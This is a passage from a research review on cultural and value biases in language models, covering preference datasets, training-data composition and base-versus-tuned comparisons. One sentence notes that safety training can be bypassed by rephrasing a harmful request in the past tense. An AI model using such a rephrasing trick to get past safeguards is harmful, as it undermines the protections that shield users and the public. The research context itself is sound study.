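Czolgowski and Iyasele cite this study as evidence that the cultural content of training data matters more than its language. The results for CALM2 and llm-jp support this, since they scored 19 and 7 percentage points higher with Japanese judgments in English than with foreign judgments in Japanese. For Swallow, the difference was less than one point (76.3% against 75.5%). Language mattered too, since all three models did best with Japanese judgments in the original Japanese.

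Factors other than culture may partly explain even the clear results. The Japanese training and test sentences come from the same collection, so they share topics and style as well as moral views. Jinnai notes that the two groups of judges also came from different crowdsourcing sites. Swallow's answers matched the English speakers' judgments most often, 79% of the time, after it was trained on the Japanese judgments, which is hard to explain by the model learning Japanese values.

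In a second experiment, Jinnai tuned CALM2 on ordinary chatbot requests translated from English, with a scoring model choosing the preferred responses. Only about 0.4% of the messages used to train that scoring model were in Japanese. CALM2's agreement with the Japanese judgments still rose from 56% to 72%, a larger rise than after training on those judgments in English. Much of the improvement in both experiments probably came from the model getting better at answering questions in general.

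### Ratings from native speakers

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) compiled 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and had native speakers rate responses from nine models from 1 to 10. To cover things that locals rarely write down, students who had moved abroad searched for posts about culture shock and turned them into questions. For DPO, the researchers paired the highest-rated response to each question with the lowest-rated one.

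This dataset improved models more than general preference datasets 3 to 17 times its size did. Gemma 2 9B's average score rose from 6.5 to 6.9 out of 10 on Chinese culture, from 5.3 to 5.8 on Arab culture and from 5.1 to 5.3 on Japanese culture. Mistral 7B, which started much lower, gained less than 0.1 points on Chinese and Japanese culture and about 0.3 on Arab culture.

Guo and colleagues conclude that tuning helps models that already have a fair amount of knowledge and does little for weak ones, but their results don't fully fit that conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B started at 3.8 on Chinese culture, barely above Mistral's 3.5, and gained more than a point, the largest improvement of any model. A model with a low score may have knowledge it hasn't learned to use, and preference tuning can bring that out.

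Only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators wrote and rated most of the material. Additional annotators mostly agreed with them on a sample. This is reassuring for questions about customs but less so for questions of opinion, because two people can't represent the Arab world even if they agree.

### When every candidate has the same outlook

When annotators choose among responses from nine models, at least one response may well be correct on a factual question, but all of them may lean the same way on a question of values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Annotators who would prefer a reply that draws on faith can't choose one if the models never write it.

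In their study of everyday requests, a set of four answers from one model contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. If the draws were independent and every prompt were alike, the chance p that a single answer is traditional would satisfy:

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15

This gives a p of about 4%, so an annotator would have to read about 23 such answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. Real prompts differ, so the traditional answers probably come mostly from a few of them, and for many prompts an annotator might never see one.

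The researchers' solution is negatively correlated sampling, which means drawing answers so that each one makes others of the same kind less likely. In practice, they just told the model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The prompt didn't mention tradition or religion, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

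Replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the difference. Four ordinary answers from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and nearly all asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four diverse answers, one suggested spending five minutes on the task first, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this variety helps training, using prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects. They compared three ways of producing the four candidates: Llama 3.3 70B wrote them independently, they came from 21 different models, or Llama wrote them together after being told to make them diverse. GPT-4o then picked the candidate that best fitted a given value, as a stand-in for annotators who all hold that value.

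The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare the models' answers from before and after training. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B trained with DPO.

| Value to be learned | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
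| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

One model with the right instruction did better than 21 models without it. Adding more models does little when their answers reflect the same outlook, and in many sets the four candidates were probably so similar that GPT-4o had no basis for preferring one. Ties were broken at random, so the model could learn nothing from those choices.

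Zhang and colleagues summarize the improvement as a rise in win rates from near chance to about 70–90%. This holds for most combinations of value and training method, but win rates for secular-rational values reached only 55–70% because the models' ordinary answers were already secular, so there was less to change.

The experiment also compared fine-tuning with prompting. Including ten preferred answers from the diverse sets in the prompt gave win rates of 53 to 59% for traditional values and 43 to 53% for survival values. Fine-tuning on the full set gave 70 to 83% for traditional values and 74 to 88% for survival values. This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can change a default that examples in a prompt hardly affect, although the experiment didn't compare fine-tuning with a plain instruction to answer traditionally.

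GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, so no traditional person confirmed that the new answers were better. The researchers reply that they were testing whether a model can learn a consistent preference, which requires only a consistent judge. The failure with ordinary candidates therefore stands even if GPT-4o's judgments of what is traditional are odd. The success with diverse candidates is harder to interpret, because a model might win by mentioning grandparents and prayer in every answer, and a religious user who asks for productivity tips may not want that.

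The model also writes the candidate answers, so if its idea of a traditional answer is a caricature, annotators can only choose between the caricature and the usual advice. Having people from the culture write the answers would avoid this but cost far more.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For the first message of each conversation, annotators chose between three diverse answers and one ordinary answer from Llama. Their instructions were to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value.

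About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagree. For 44% of the comparisons, the annotators also explained their choice. These explanations could help researchers separate people who chose an answer for its values from people who chose it for its length.

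The annotators are not typical of their countries. In India, 69% were men, 74% were under 35 and about 82% had completed some form of post-secondary education. The researchers provide a subset of 2,215 people that is better balanced by age, gender and ethnicity but still highly educated. None of the five countries is in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia. A developer who wants better marriage advice for Nigerians would have to collect new data but could use the same method.

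### Preferences that conflict

Better candidate answers reveal disagreements that ordinary datasets hide, and DPO doesn't handle disagreement well. If half the annotators prefer answer A and half prefer answer B, their choices cancel out. The loss is then lowest when the balance between A and B is the same as before training, so the model's default stays in place. *MixDPO* (2026) modifies DPO to account for how strong preferences are, and tests the change on data from people who disagree, using Community Alignment and PRISM.

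Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuMA* that one shared set of weights will always tend towards a bland average of conflicting cultures. They give the model eight LoRA adapters and a router that picks two for each piece of text. The router uses both the text and a description of the user, such as a 55-year-old Buddhist living in Thailand. The model can then use different adapters for users with different values, so training on one group's preferences interferes less with what it has learned from another.

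This version of Llama 3.1 8B correctly predicted 50.5% of individual people's WVS answers from their profiles, compared with 45.3% after full fine-tuning of a single set of weights. On Community Alignment prompts, GPT-4o judged the Qwen3 8B version better than the original model in about 78% of comparisons, against roughly 65% for models with one shared set of weights. Five experts checked 100 of these comparisons and mostly agreed with its judgments.

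The researchers also offer a proof that shared weights must produce an average, but it assumes that the model's answers form a single cluster, like a bell curve. Language models aren't limited in that way, since they can give "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" a probability of 50% each, or change their answer when the prompt describes a different person. The test results are therefore better evidence than the proof, and they show a useful but partial improvement.

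Such a service would also have to know or guess each user's religion and age, which some users would rather not reveal.

### Principles written with the public

Developers can also change the written principles used in preference tuning. In constitutional AI, a model does part of the annotators' work by comparing candidate responses according to a list of principles. Whoever writes the list has a large influence on the model's values.

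In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project let about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, the model showed less bias than the original on nine social dimensions in a test of stereotypes, and its general knowledge score stayed within 0.1% of the original's. The experiment showed that a company could train a working model on principles from the public. But all the participants were American, and the test didn't measure whether the model's values match those of people elsewhere.

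In August 2025, OpenAI reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that describes the behavior it wants, and changed some passages where the two differed. A sample of that size includes few people from any one country, so it can reveal common objections but not what Nigerians or Indonesians as a whole would prefer.

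Principles are easier to inspect than thousands of individual choices, and people can argue about them in public. Fine-tuning with principles still requires varied candidate responses, though.

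## Changing what models are trained on

Fine-tuning on better examples helps only if the model has already learned something about the relevant culture. If hardly anyone has written about how families in a region arrange marriages, a prompt can't bring out the details, and a model that writes varied candidate responses will have to invent them. People who make this argument want to change the training data itself.

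The case for changing the training data is stronger for cultures that rarely appear in the data than for better-documented ones. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data are public, write about food and clothing in 110 cultures, then traced the items it mentioned back to the data. The model produced more texts with items it had memorized as belonging to a culture when that culture was common in the data, and produced none for some rare cultures. It also tended to mention extremely common items whichever culture the prompt named. By contrast, Gemma 2 9B already chose the right answer for Turkey, a better-documented country, nine times out of ten once the prompt named the country.

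A second argument applies even when the model has the knowledge. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to training models on barely curated data and correcting them afterwards, which they call "fix it in post". One of their examples is DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that drew mostly white men when users asked for a CEO. OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but didn't change the model. Putting the user's country in a system prompt is a similar repair.

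Biderman and colleagues want researchers to study how a behavior develops during training, so that developers can notice an unwanted bias early and rebalance the data. This is more a research program than a ready method, and they say fairness research lags behind other fields in this kind of study. Much of their evidence that later corrections are fragile comes from safety training, which users can sometimes get around just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Cultural fine-tuning may be either more robust than safety training or less.

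### How much of the data is about culture

Sahu and colleagues at Cohere Labs make the most detailed case for changing the data. They argue that cultural content narrows between pretraining and the later stages. To measure this, they used Cohere's Command A model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by culture, subject, task and the place they concerned. Their definition of "cultural" was broad. It included a request to add up the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees, but not "Tell me about Mount Everest."

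Three native speakers per language checked the labels on 100 requests in each of English, Hindi, Arabic, French, Korean, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. The model's labels for places agreed with the majority at 0.85 or higher in every language except Korean (0.49). Its agreement with the majority on culture was generally lower, ranging from 0.11 in Traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. People also disagreed with each other about culture, with agreement between 0.24 in French and 0.57 in Korean. The figures on which countries the data describe are therefore more reliable than those on how much of the data is cultural. All the checked requests came from the handwritten Aya Dataset, so the check did not cover web pages or math problems.

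In a second check, the model chose the expected label for 68 to 100% of items from four cultural benchmarks. But its instructions included examples from those benchmarks, which made the test easier.

The table shows the percentage of samples with cultural content in the main dataset for each stage.

| Subject | Pretraining (CulturaX) | Supervised fine-tuning (Dolci Instruct) | Preference tuning (UltraFeedback) | Reasoning (OpenThoughts) |
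|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and arts | 88% | 49% | 36% | 26% |
| Social sciences | 87% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| General | 74% | 28% | 30% | 8% |
| Medicine | 30% | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| Mathematics | 18% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| All subjects | 65% | 12% | 18% | 1% |

The overall cultural share rises from 12% to 18% between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, although Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from stage to stage. The rise is due to math, which makes up 42% of the Dolci sample but only 4% of UltraFeedback, because few math problems mention a culture. Without the math items, the shares are 18.4% and 18.7%. The cultural share falls between these two stages in seven of the 11 subjects, but it rises slightly in the large "general" category.

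Technical subjects explain only part of the much larger drop after pretraining. If Dolci kept its mix of subjects but each subject were as cultural as in the pretraining sample, its cultural share would be about 35%, nearly three times the actual figure. Part of the remaining drop may come from labeling only the requests in the later stages, since a long web page is far more likely than a one-line request to mention a holiday or a local dish.

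Real requests are a fairer comparison than pretraining data. In ShareLM, a collection of conversations with AI that users submitted, 24% of the samples were cultural, twice the share in Dolci. By that standard, supervised fine-tuning still has too little cultural material, but the shortfall is much smaller than the comparison with pretraining suggests.

The labels also capture only explicit references to culture. A request for relationship advice would probably count as having no cultural content if it named no country or custom, yet an example answer telling the user to follow their heart could teach a model an individualist default. The funnel is therefore better evidence about missing knowledge than about where the models' values come from.

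### Two attempts to use the labels

Sahu and colleagues then tested whether their labels could improve Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They used a version of Dolci in which they had translated 50,000 English requests into 66 other languages.

The first experiment further trained the finished model, Tiny Aya Global, on only the 15% of items with cultural content. The second started from the base model and used all the data, once with labels and once without. The table gives average accuracy across languages.

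| Test | Tiny Aya Global | After cultural items only | Base model trained without labels | Base model trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| BLEnD (everyday facts) | 32.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 67.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Multilingual math | 60.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| General knowledge | 53.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

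Training on the cultural items alone barely changed the etiquette score and lowered the math score by five points. This suggests that filtering an ordinary dataset may not fix the problem. Sahu and colleagues call the result disappointing and suggest that data collected deliberately for its cultural content would work better.

Adding labels worked better, raising the NormAd score by eight points and the BBQ score by six. One BBQ question describes Tanisha Jackson and Jenny Huynh arriving at a courthouse and asks which of them abstains from drugs. The text gives no reason to pick either, so a model that picks one is relying on a stereotype. Even with the labels, the model trained from the base was almost 20 points behind Tiny Aya Global on BBQ.

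The eight-point gain on NormAd also depends on the model answering without reasoning first, and it comes from prompts in many languages. When the model reasoned before answering, the version with labels scored about four points lower than the version without, both in English and across languages. Each result comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be chance. The gain on etiquette is promising, but it would be risky to expect it from a model that reasons first.

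### How the labels work

In *Treasure Hunt*, D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) designed the method for any kind of request that is rare in the training data. They report a relative improvement of up to 14.1% on one of their tasks, repairing faulty code.

Sahu and colleagues trained a model on examples that carry short labels, such as "Korea" for the place and "writing" for the task. The labels appear after the request and again before the answer. Users won't type these labels, so the model has to learn to infer them from the request and write them before it answers. To teach it this, they removed all the labels from the request in half of the examples and dropped about half of the labels at random from each example.

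This could help with rare content because it connects examples that otherwise have little in common. A question about tipping in Seoul and an email to a Korean manager share few words, but both carry the label "Korea". The model may then more easily apply what it learns from one to the other. But the label adds no facts, which would explain why the NormAd score rose while the score on BLEnD, a test of facts, fell by a point.

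### Labels during pretraining

Developers can also use labels in pretraining, when models learn most of their facts. The simplest label is a document's web address, which often shows the country and is already present in many collections. A model trained only on documents with addresses does worse when they are missing, so *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) includes them for the first 90% of training and leaves them out for the rest.

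*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether such labels help a model give the right answer for each country. A typical model gives September as the start of the school year, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia, India and Japan. The researchers suspect that the model has learned the dates for all these countries but not which date belongs to which country.

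Researchers trained pairs of small models from scratch on English-language news from four continents. Both models in a pair were trained on the same articles, but one model's training data also included labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. Each test question had different correct answers in two countries, and a model passed if it preferred the right answer for each country. When the prompt gave the location, the labels raised the pass rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with 3 billion.

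Those gains are small, and no model could switch without a location in the prompt. The larger labeled model also gained 13.5 points on BLEnD, 5.1 on NormAd and 8.4 on GlobalOpinionQA. The GlobalOpinionQA gain is a rare sign that a change in pretraining can affect answers about opinions as well as facts. But the gains depended on including the location with the question, so they don't show that the model's default opinions had changed.

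Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on data that left out one continent at a time. The models were worse at predicting text from the omitted continent, and labels didn't make up for the missing articles. This supports the claim that developers can't bring out of a model what its training data never contained, at least for small models and news text. The researchers conclude that labels and broader data collection serve different purposes.

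### More languages without more cultures

The obvious way to broaden the data is to add languages, since language carries culture. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that after researchers translated models' answers from various languages into English, a language model could usually still identify which language's culture they reflected. But many languages are spoken in more than one country, and a model that is good at a language doesn't necessarily match its speakers' values.

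Rystrøm and colleagues tested this with three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write down the replies, rather than give its own opinion. They then compared the share of imagined people in favor with the share in real surveys.

Gemma models with better language skills matched the speakers' values better in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, this was true only in English; the relationship was negative in Dutch and not statistically significant in Danish and Portuguese. When writing in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones. In Danish, three of the six were closer to American values than to Danish ones. None showed this bias in Portuguese.

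The strongest predictor of a good match was how consistently a model answered reworded versions of the same question. Some of the poor matches may therefore be noise, but even the best match had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the survey data. The study covers four European languages and models from 2024 or earlier, so it can't rule out a closer link between language skill and cultural values in newer models. But it is good evidence against assuming that a model with better Dutch will give answers closer to Dutch values.

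The data themselves suggest another reason. Sahu and colleagues counted which places the cultural documents in each language of their pretraining sample concern.

| Language | Most common places in its cultural documents |
|---|---|
| Amharic | Ethiopia 73%, Turkey 3%, Eritrea 2% |
| Arabic | Egypt 19%, Saudi Arabia 11%, Morocco 6% |
| English | United States 18%, India 8%, United Kingdom 4% |
| Portuguese | Brazil 74%, Portugal 11%, United States 1% |
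| Spanish | Spain 32%, Mexico 13%, Argentina 13% |

Mexico has more than twice as many people as Spain but less than half of Spain's share of the Spanish-language documents. Nigeria isn't among the top five places represented in the English documents, so adding more English text of the same kind would do little for Nigerian users.

As Sahu and colleagues added languages to the count, the number of places kept rising, but the overall share of cultural content soon leveled off. Only one African country was among the 50 most common places. India came first, partly because it has many languages and every language except English had equal weight in the sample.

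These counts are based on what a document is about, not who wrote it, so a German tourist's blog about Rajasthan is counted under India. Text about a country can teach a model about local festivals without teaching it what people there believe. This may partly explain why the Indian models that Agarwal and colleagues tested didn't clearly favor Indian opinion.

Adding more text may not fix every gap in knowledge either. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, compared how models handle 58,086 names and other items from Arab and Western cultures. The performance gap between the two cultures was smaller in English than in Arabic. In Arabic, models performed poorly even on items that were frequent in the pretraining data if the word had several meanings or also appeared in other languages that use the Arabic script. They trace this to how text is split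 into tokens, and larger Arabic vocabularies made it worse. Developers who add Arabic text may therefore also have to change how that text is tokenized.

### Where better data could come from

The easiest text to add is text that developers already have but don't use. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that 42% of the content in a late 2025 release of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, was in English and 6% was in Russian, the next most common language. Yet Biderman and colleagues note that when developers describe their models' training data, English often makes up at least 90% of it. Much of the imbalance therefore seems to come from what developers select. They could reduce it by using more of the existing pages in other languages, though they would have to find good pages in languages where the quality is often poor.

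Translating training data covers many languages quickly, but the translations keep the content of the original. In experiments by Sahu and colleagues, a model scored 24% on multilingual math after training on English data only and 55% after training on a translated version of that data. On BLEnD's questions in local languages, its score rose only from 26% to 30%. Translation evidently made the model much better at working in other languages but taught it little about the places where people speak them. In earlier work cited by Shahid, Faisal and Anastasopoulos also found that a dataset's content matters more than the number of languages it covers.

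Generated text can be more local. *Marco-MoE* (2026), which presents a family of multilingual models, generates pretraining documents from broad cultural themes and keeps only those with a high quality score whose apparent country fits the language. Adding these documents consistently improved the models' scores on local knowledge. But as with CultureSPA, the generating model passes on its own mistakes and stereotypes, so the method is least dependable for the cultures that most need better coverage.

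The remaining option is to ask people for training data. For *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) spent a year working with 2,997 people in 119 countries. These people wrote requests and answers in languages they spoke fluently, and the researchers encouraged them to draw on their own culture, history and literature. Contributors also corrected existing examples and rated one another's work. The resulting dataset has 204,114 examples in 65 languages, including Wolof, a West African language that the organizers hadn't originally planned to include.

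Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 68% of Aya's newly written requests, compared with 12% in Dolci, even though Aya's contributors were not limited to cultural topics. None of the general fine-tuning sets they examined had a share close to Aya's. This difference is probably the best argument for letting people in many countries write the data.

Aya is not a balanced sample of the world, though. Asian languages made up 59% of contributions and African languages 27%. About 68% of registered users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. Some countries, including Afghanistan and Kuwait, had only one registered user. Younger volunteers for an AI project may also have less traditional views on marriage than their parents.

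Size is another limit. Dolci has about ten times as many examples, and developers can produce more synthetic ones in days. *Aya Model* (2024) describes human-written data as far more expensive to collect, especially in many languages. A reasonable compromise would be to pay people to write examples for places with little useful text on the web and use existing text elsewhere.

### A broad mixture from the start

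Some developers have already pretrained large models on data deliberately chosen to cover many languages. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two Swiss models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the data is in languages other than English. The developers published the data and code, so other researchers can check what the models were trained on.

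The closest comparison is with OLMo2, another fully open model family, which focuses on English. The table shows the smaller models' accuracy on tests of regional knowledge. The base and fine-tuned columns use different scoring methods, so scores are comparable only within each pair.

| Test | Apertus 8B, base | OLMo2 7B, base | Apertus 8B, fine-tuned | OLMo2 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
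| INCLUDE (regional facts, 44 languages) | 55% | 34% | 54% | 36% |
| Questions about Switzerland | 62% | 53% | 63% | 47% |
| BLEnD | 72% | 73% | 64% | 61% |
| CulturalBench | 55% | 70% | 73% | 73% |

Apertus was far ahead on INCLUDE, which has questions in many languages. On CulturalBench, which is in English, the Apertus base model was well behind, and fine-tuning only brought it level. The broad mixture helped with facts in other languages, but these results don't show that it taught the model more about other cultures overall. The two models also differ in many ways besides their mix of languages, and none of these tests measures values.

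The larger Apertus base model did worse than Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on all of these tests, including the one about Switzerland, where it scored 60% to Llama's 69%. A broad training mixture evidently doesn't guarantee better local knowledge than a strong general model has. Nobody outside Meta can say exactly why Llama did better, because Meta hasn't released its training data.

The usual objection to changing pretraining is cost. Training Apertus took up to 4,096 graphics processors, more than most universities and startups can afford. A government that wants better advice for its citizens can't pay for a run that size each time a test shows a gap. Sahu and colleagues accept that most development outside the largest companies now happens after pretraining.

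But a company that is about to train a new model has to pay for the computing anyway, and changing the mixture of training data doesn't have to add to the cost. Keeping web addresses in the data costs almost nothing, and in the MAPLE experiments, models trained with them needed less training to predict text as accurately as models trained without them. Those who can't pretrain a model can still fine-tune one on better data, as Sahu and colleagues did using 16 processors for each run.

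With a fixed amount of training, adding more Tamil or Amharic text means training on less of something else, and the effect of that is harder to estimate. On MMLU, a widely used English test of general knowledge, the larger Apertus base model scored 65%, while an OLMo2 model less than half its size scored 72%. But the smaller Apertus model slightly outscored its OLMo2 counterpart, so the language mixture may not explain the larger model's lower score. Developers also don't know how much other text they would have to give up because, as Sahu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has established how much cultural data a model needs.

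## Where in training the shared bias comes from

The arguments for better pretraining data and for better fine-tuning rest on different assumptions about where the bias comes from. If it comes from the pretraining text, a base model should already lean the same way as its tuned version, and fine-tuning should only strengthen or weaken that lean. If it comes from fine-tuning, the base model should have no consistent lean, or a different one, and the shared bias should appear only after developers train the model on example answers or preferences.

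A base model and its fine-tuned version are difficult to compare fairly. The base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so researchers have to give it a different prompt, and that alone can change the answers. A recent base model may also carry traces of earlier fine-tuning. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Alibaba used tuned Qwen2 models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it.

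### Which countries models choose

The study that found a preference for Japan also offers some of the most direct evidence that the bias comes from fine-tuning. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to draft 1,320 short questions on 66 subjects, such as "What traditional dances exist?", and translated them into 24 languages, from English and Chinese to Hausa and Basque. The questions named no place, and the prompt told the model being tested to choose one. GPT-4o-mini then listed up to five places mentioned in each answer. In a manual check of 264 answers, it was right 98% of the time.

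Eight models answered all 31,680 versions of the questions. In 66% of answers, they named a country where the language of the prompt is official. This share was lowest in English, at 31%, and highest in Assamese, at 83%. The table also shows how often each model named Japan in languages other than Japanese, and the United States in languages other than English.

| Model | Country where the language is official | Japan | United States | No place identified |
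|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 811 | 944 | 1,136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 | 1,853 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 | 2,063 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 | 887 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 | 4,815 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 | 2,485 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71% | 1,861 | 483 | 1,502 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 | 877 |

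Five models named Japan more often than the United States, two did the reverse, and Gemini named them equally often. (The paper also says that six of the eight preferred Japan, which doesn't match its counts.) Altogether, Japan came up about 13,300 times and the United States about 9,500 times, far ahead of India at about 3,900. The preference varied by subject, with the United States leading on geography and the economy, and Japan only third or fourth on politics and history.

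Japan was ahead even in English, with 2,893 mentions to 2,028 for the United States. Almost all the other mentions of English-speaking countries were of India and the United Kingdom, leaving about 180 for Nigeria, Kenya, Australia and all other countries where English is an official language combined.

These counts show which places a model picks most often, not whose values it expresses. A model could choose Japan for every question about food and still give a user in Lagos individualist advice, such as to follow their heart. Users also rarely ask a model to pick a country.

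### Before and after fine-tuning

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues then tested the base and tuned versions of eight open models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba on the English questions. The table shows the average number of mentions over the 1,320 questions.

| Place | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 148 | 341 |
| United States | 299 | 343 |
| India | 146 | 92 |
| No place identified | 243 | 13 |

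The researchers conclude that the concentration on a few countries comes mainly from fine-tuning. This is convincing for Japan, which gained mentions in all eight models, but much less so for the United States, which was already the base models' most common choice. Much of the small rise in U.S. mentions comes from tuned models answering more of the questions. Per 100 answers that named a place, the United States had about 28 mentions before tuning and 26 after, and its raw count fell in four of the eight models. On these figures, pretraining produced the American preference and fine-tuning added a Japanese one.

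Mentions of China rose in all three of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 32 to 310 in the smallest and from 67 to 192 in the largest, but fell in every model from Meta, Google and Mistral. Something in Alibaba's fine-tuning seems to have given its models a preference for the company's home country.

OLMo's developers publish versions of their models from several points in training, which makes it possible to see when the change happens.

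| Model | Japan: base → after SFT → final | United States: base → after SFT → final |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 → 130 → 163 | 97 → 520 → 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61 → 361 → 221 | 216 → 390 → 368 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35 → 395 → 478 | 186 → 212 → 171 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 35 → 453 → 386 | 186 → 213 → 289 |

The largest changes come with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and later training mostly leaves them in place. The favored country differs between models. After SFT, OLMo 2 7B named the United States four times as often as Japan, while both OLMo 3 models favored Japan. Raw counts exaggerate the rise in mentions of Japan because the OLMo 3 base model named no usable place for 608 questions, but mentions still rose from about 5 to 32 per 100 usable answers in the ordinary OLMo 3 model.

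The prompts also differed. Those for the base models included worked examples whose answers named a country, and the researchers discarded any model answer that repeated a country from the examples. When they gave the same prompt to three tuned OLMo models, Japan and the United States remained prominent, so the prompt format is probably not the main cause.

### Opinions at each stage of fine-tuning

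Survey answers also change most during supervised fine-tuning. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models predict how individual World Values Survey (WVS) respondents in 12 countries answered six questions. The prompt described each person in about 60 words, including their age, religion and general outlook. Ziaei then compared how varied the predictions were with how varied the real answers were:

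spread ratio = (standard deviation of the model's answers) / (standard deviation of people's answers)

A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's do. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had ratios of 1.21 for five Western countries and 1.22 for the other seven. Supervised fine-tuning into Tulu 3 lowered the ratios to 0.81 and 0.43. Preference tuning and a final round of reinforcement learning hardly changed them.

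Fine-tuning opened a gap that the base model didn't have, and made Nigerians and Indonesians look more alike than Germans or Australians. But the ratio measures the variety of answers, not which way they lean. Some of the base model's variety may also have been noise, since the model predicted 50.3% of answers correctly, while always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%. Fine-tuning also doesn't always produce the gap, as a tuned Qwen 3.5 model showed almost none.

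In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also tracked the direction of models' opinions. They fine-tuned four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, and regularly asked them 550 questions during training on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the issue.

Each base model went through supervised fine-tuning on two datasets separately, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, in which 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca is a set of examples written by an older OpenAI model, in which 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. Fine-tuning shifted the models' answers toward the stance most common in each dataset. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from the smallest Llama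 model by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

Subsequent preference tuning on two popular datasets usually changed the models' positions little, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points, a larger increase than Alpaca had produced on immigration. The researchers found that the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets mostly took the same position and differed in length, tone or style, which probably explains the small changes. When they had a larger Qwen model write pairs of responses that took opposite sides, direct preference optimization (DPO) on those pairs changed the tuned models' positions considerably. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that candidate responses provide little signal for preference tuning when they all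 have the same outlook.

Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study, so their results show that fine-tuning data can change a model's opinions, but they don't show that base models have none. Work by Rozado, which Czolgowski and Iyasele cite, also suggests that fine-tuning affects opinions on party politics, since chat models leaned left while their base versions were comparatively neutral.

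### Preferences that come from the base model

Evidence for the other side comes from reward models, which score candidate responses in place of annotators during preference tuning. Developers usually make a reward model by training a language model further on people's choices. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward model keeps some of the original language model's preferences.

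In an earlier experiment, two reward models from the same developer scored possible replies to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Both were trained on the same preference data, but one started from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues extended the test to ten leading reward models and 54 prompts. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models, including the base versions, assigned to these words.

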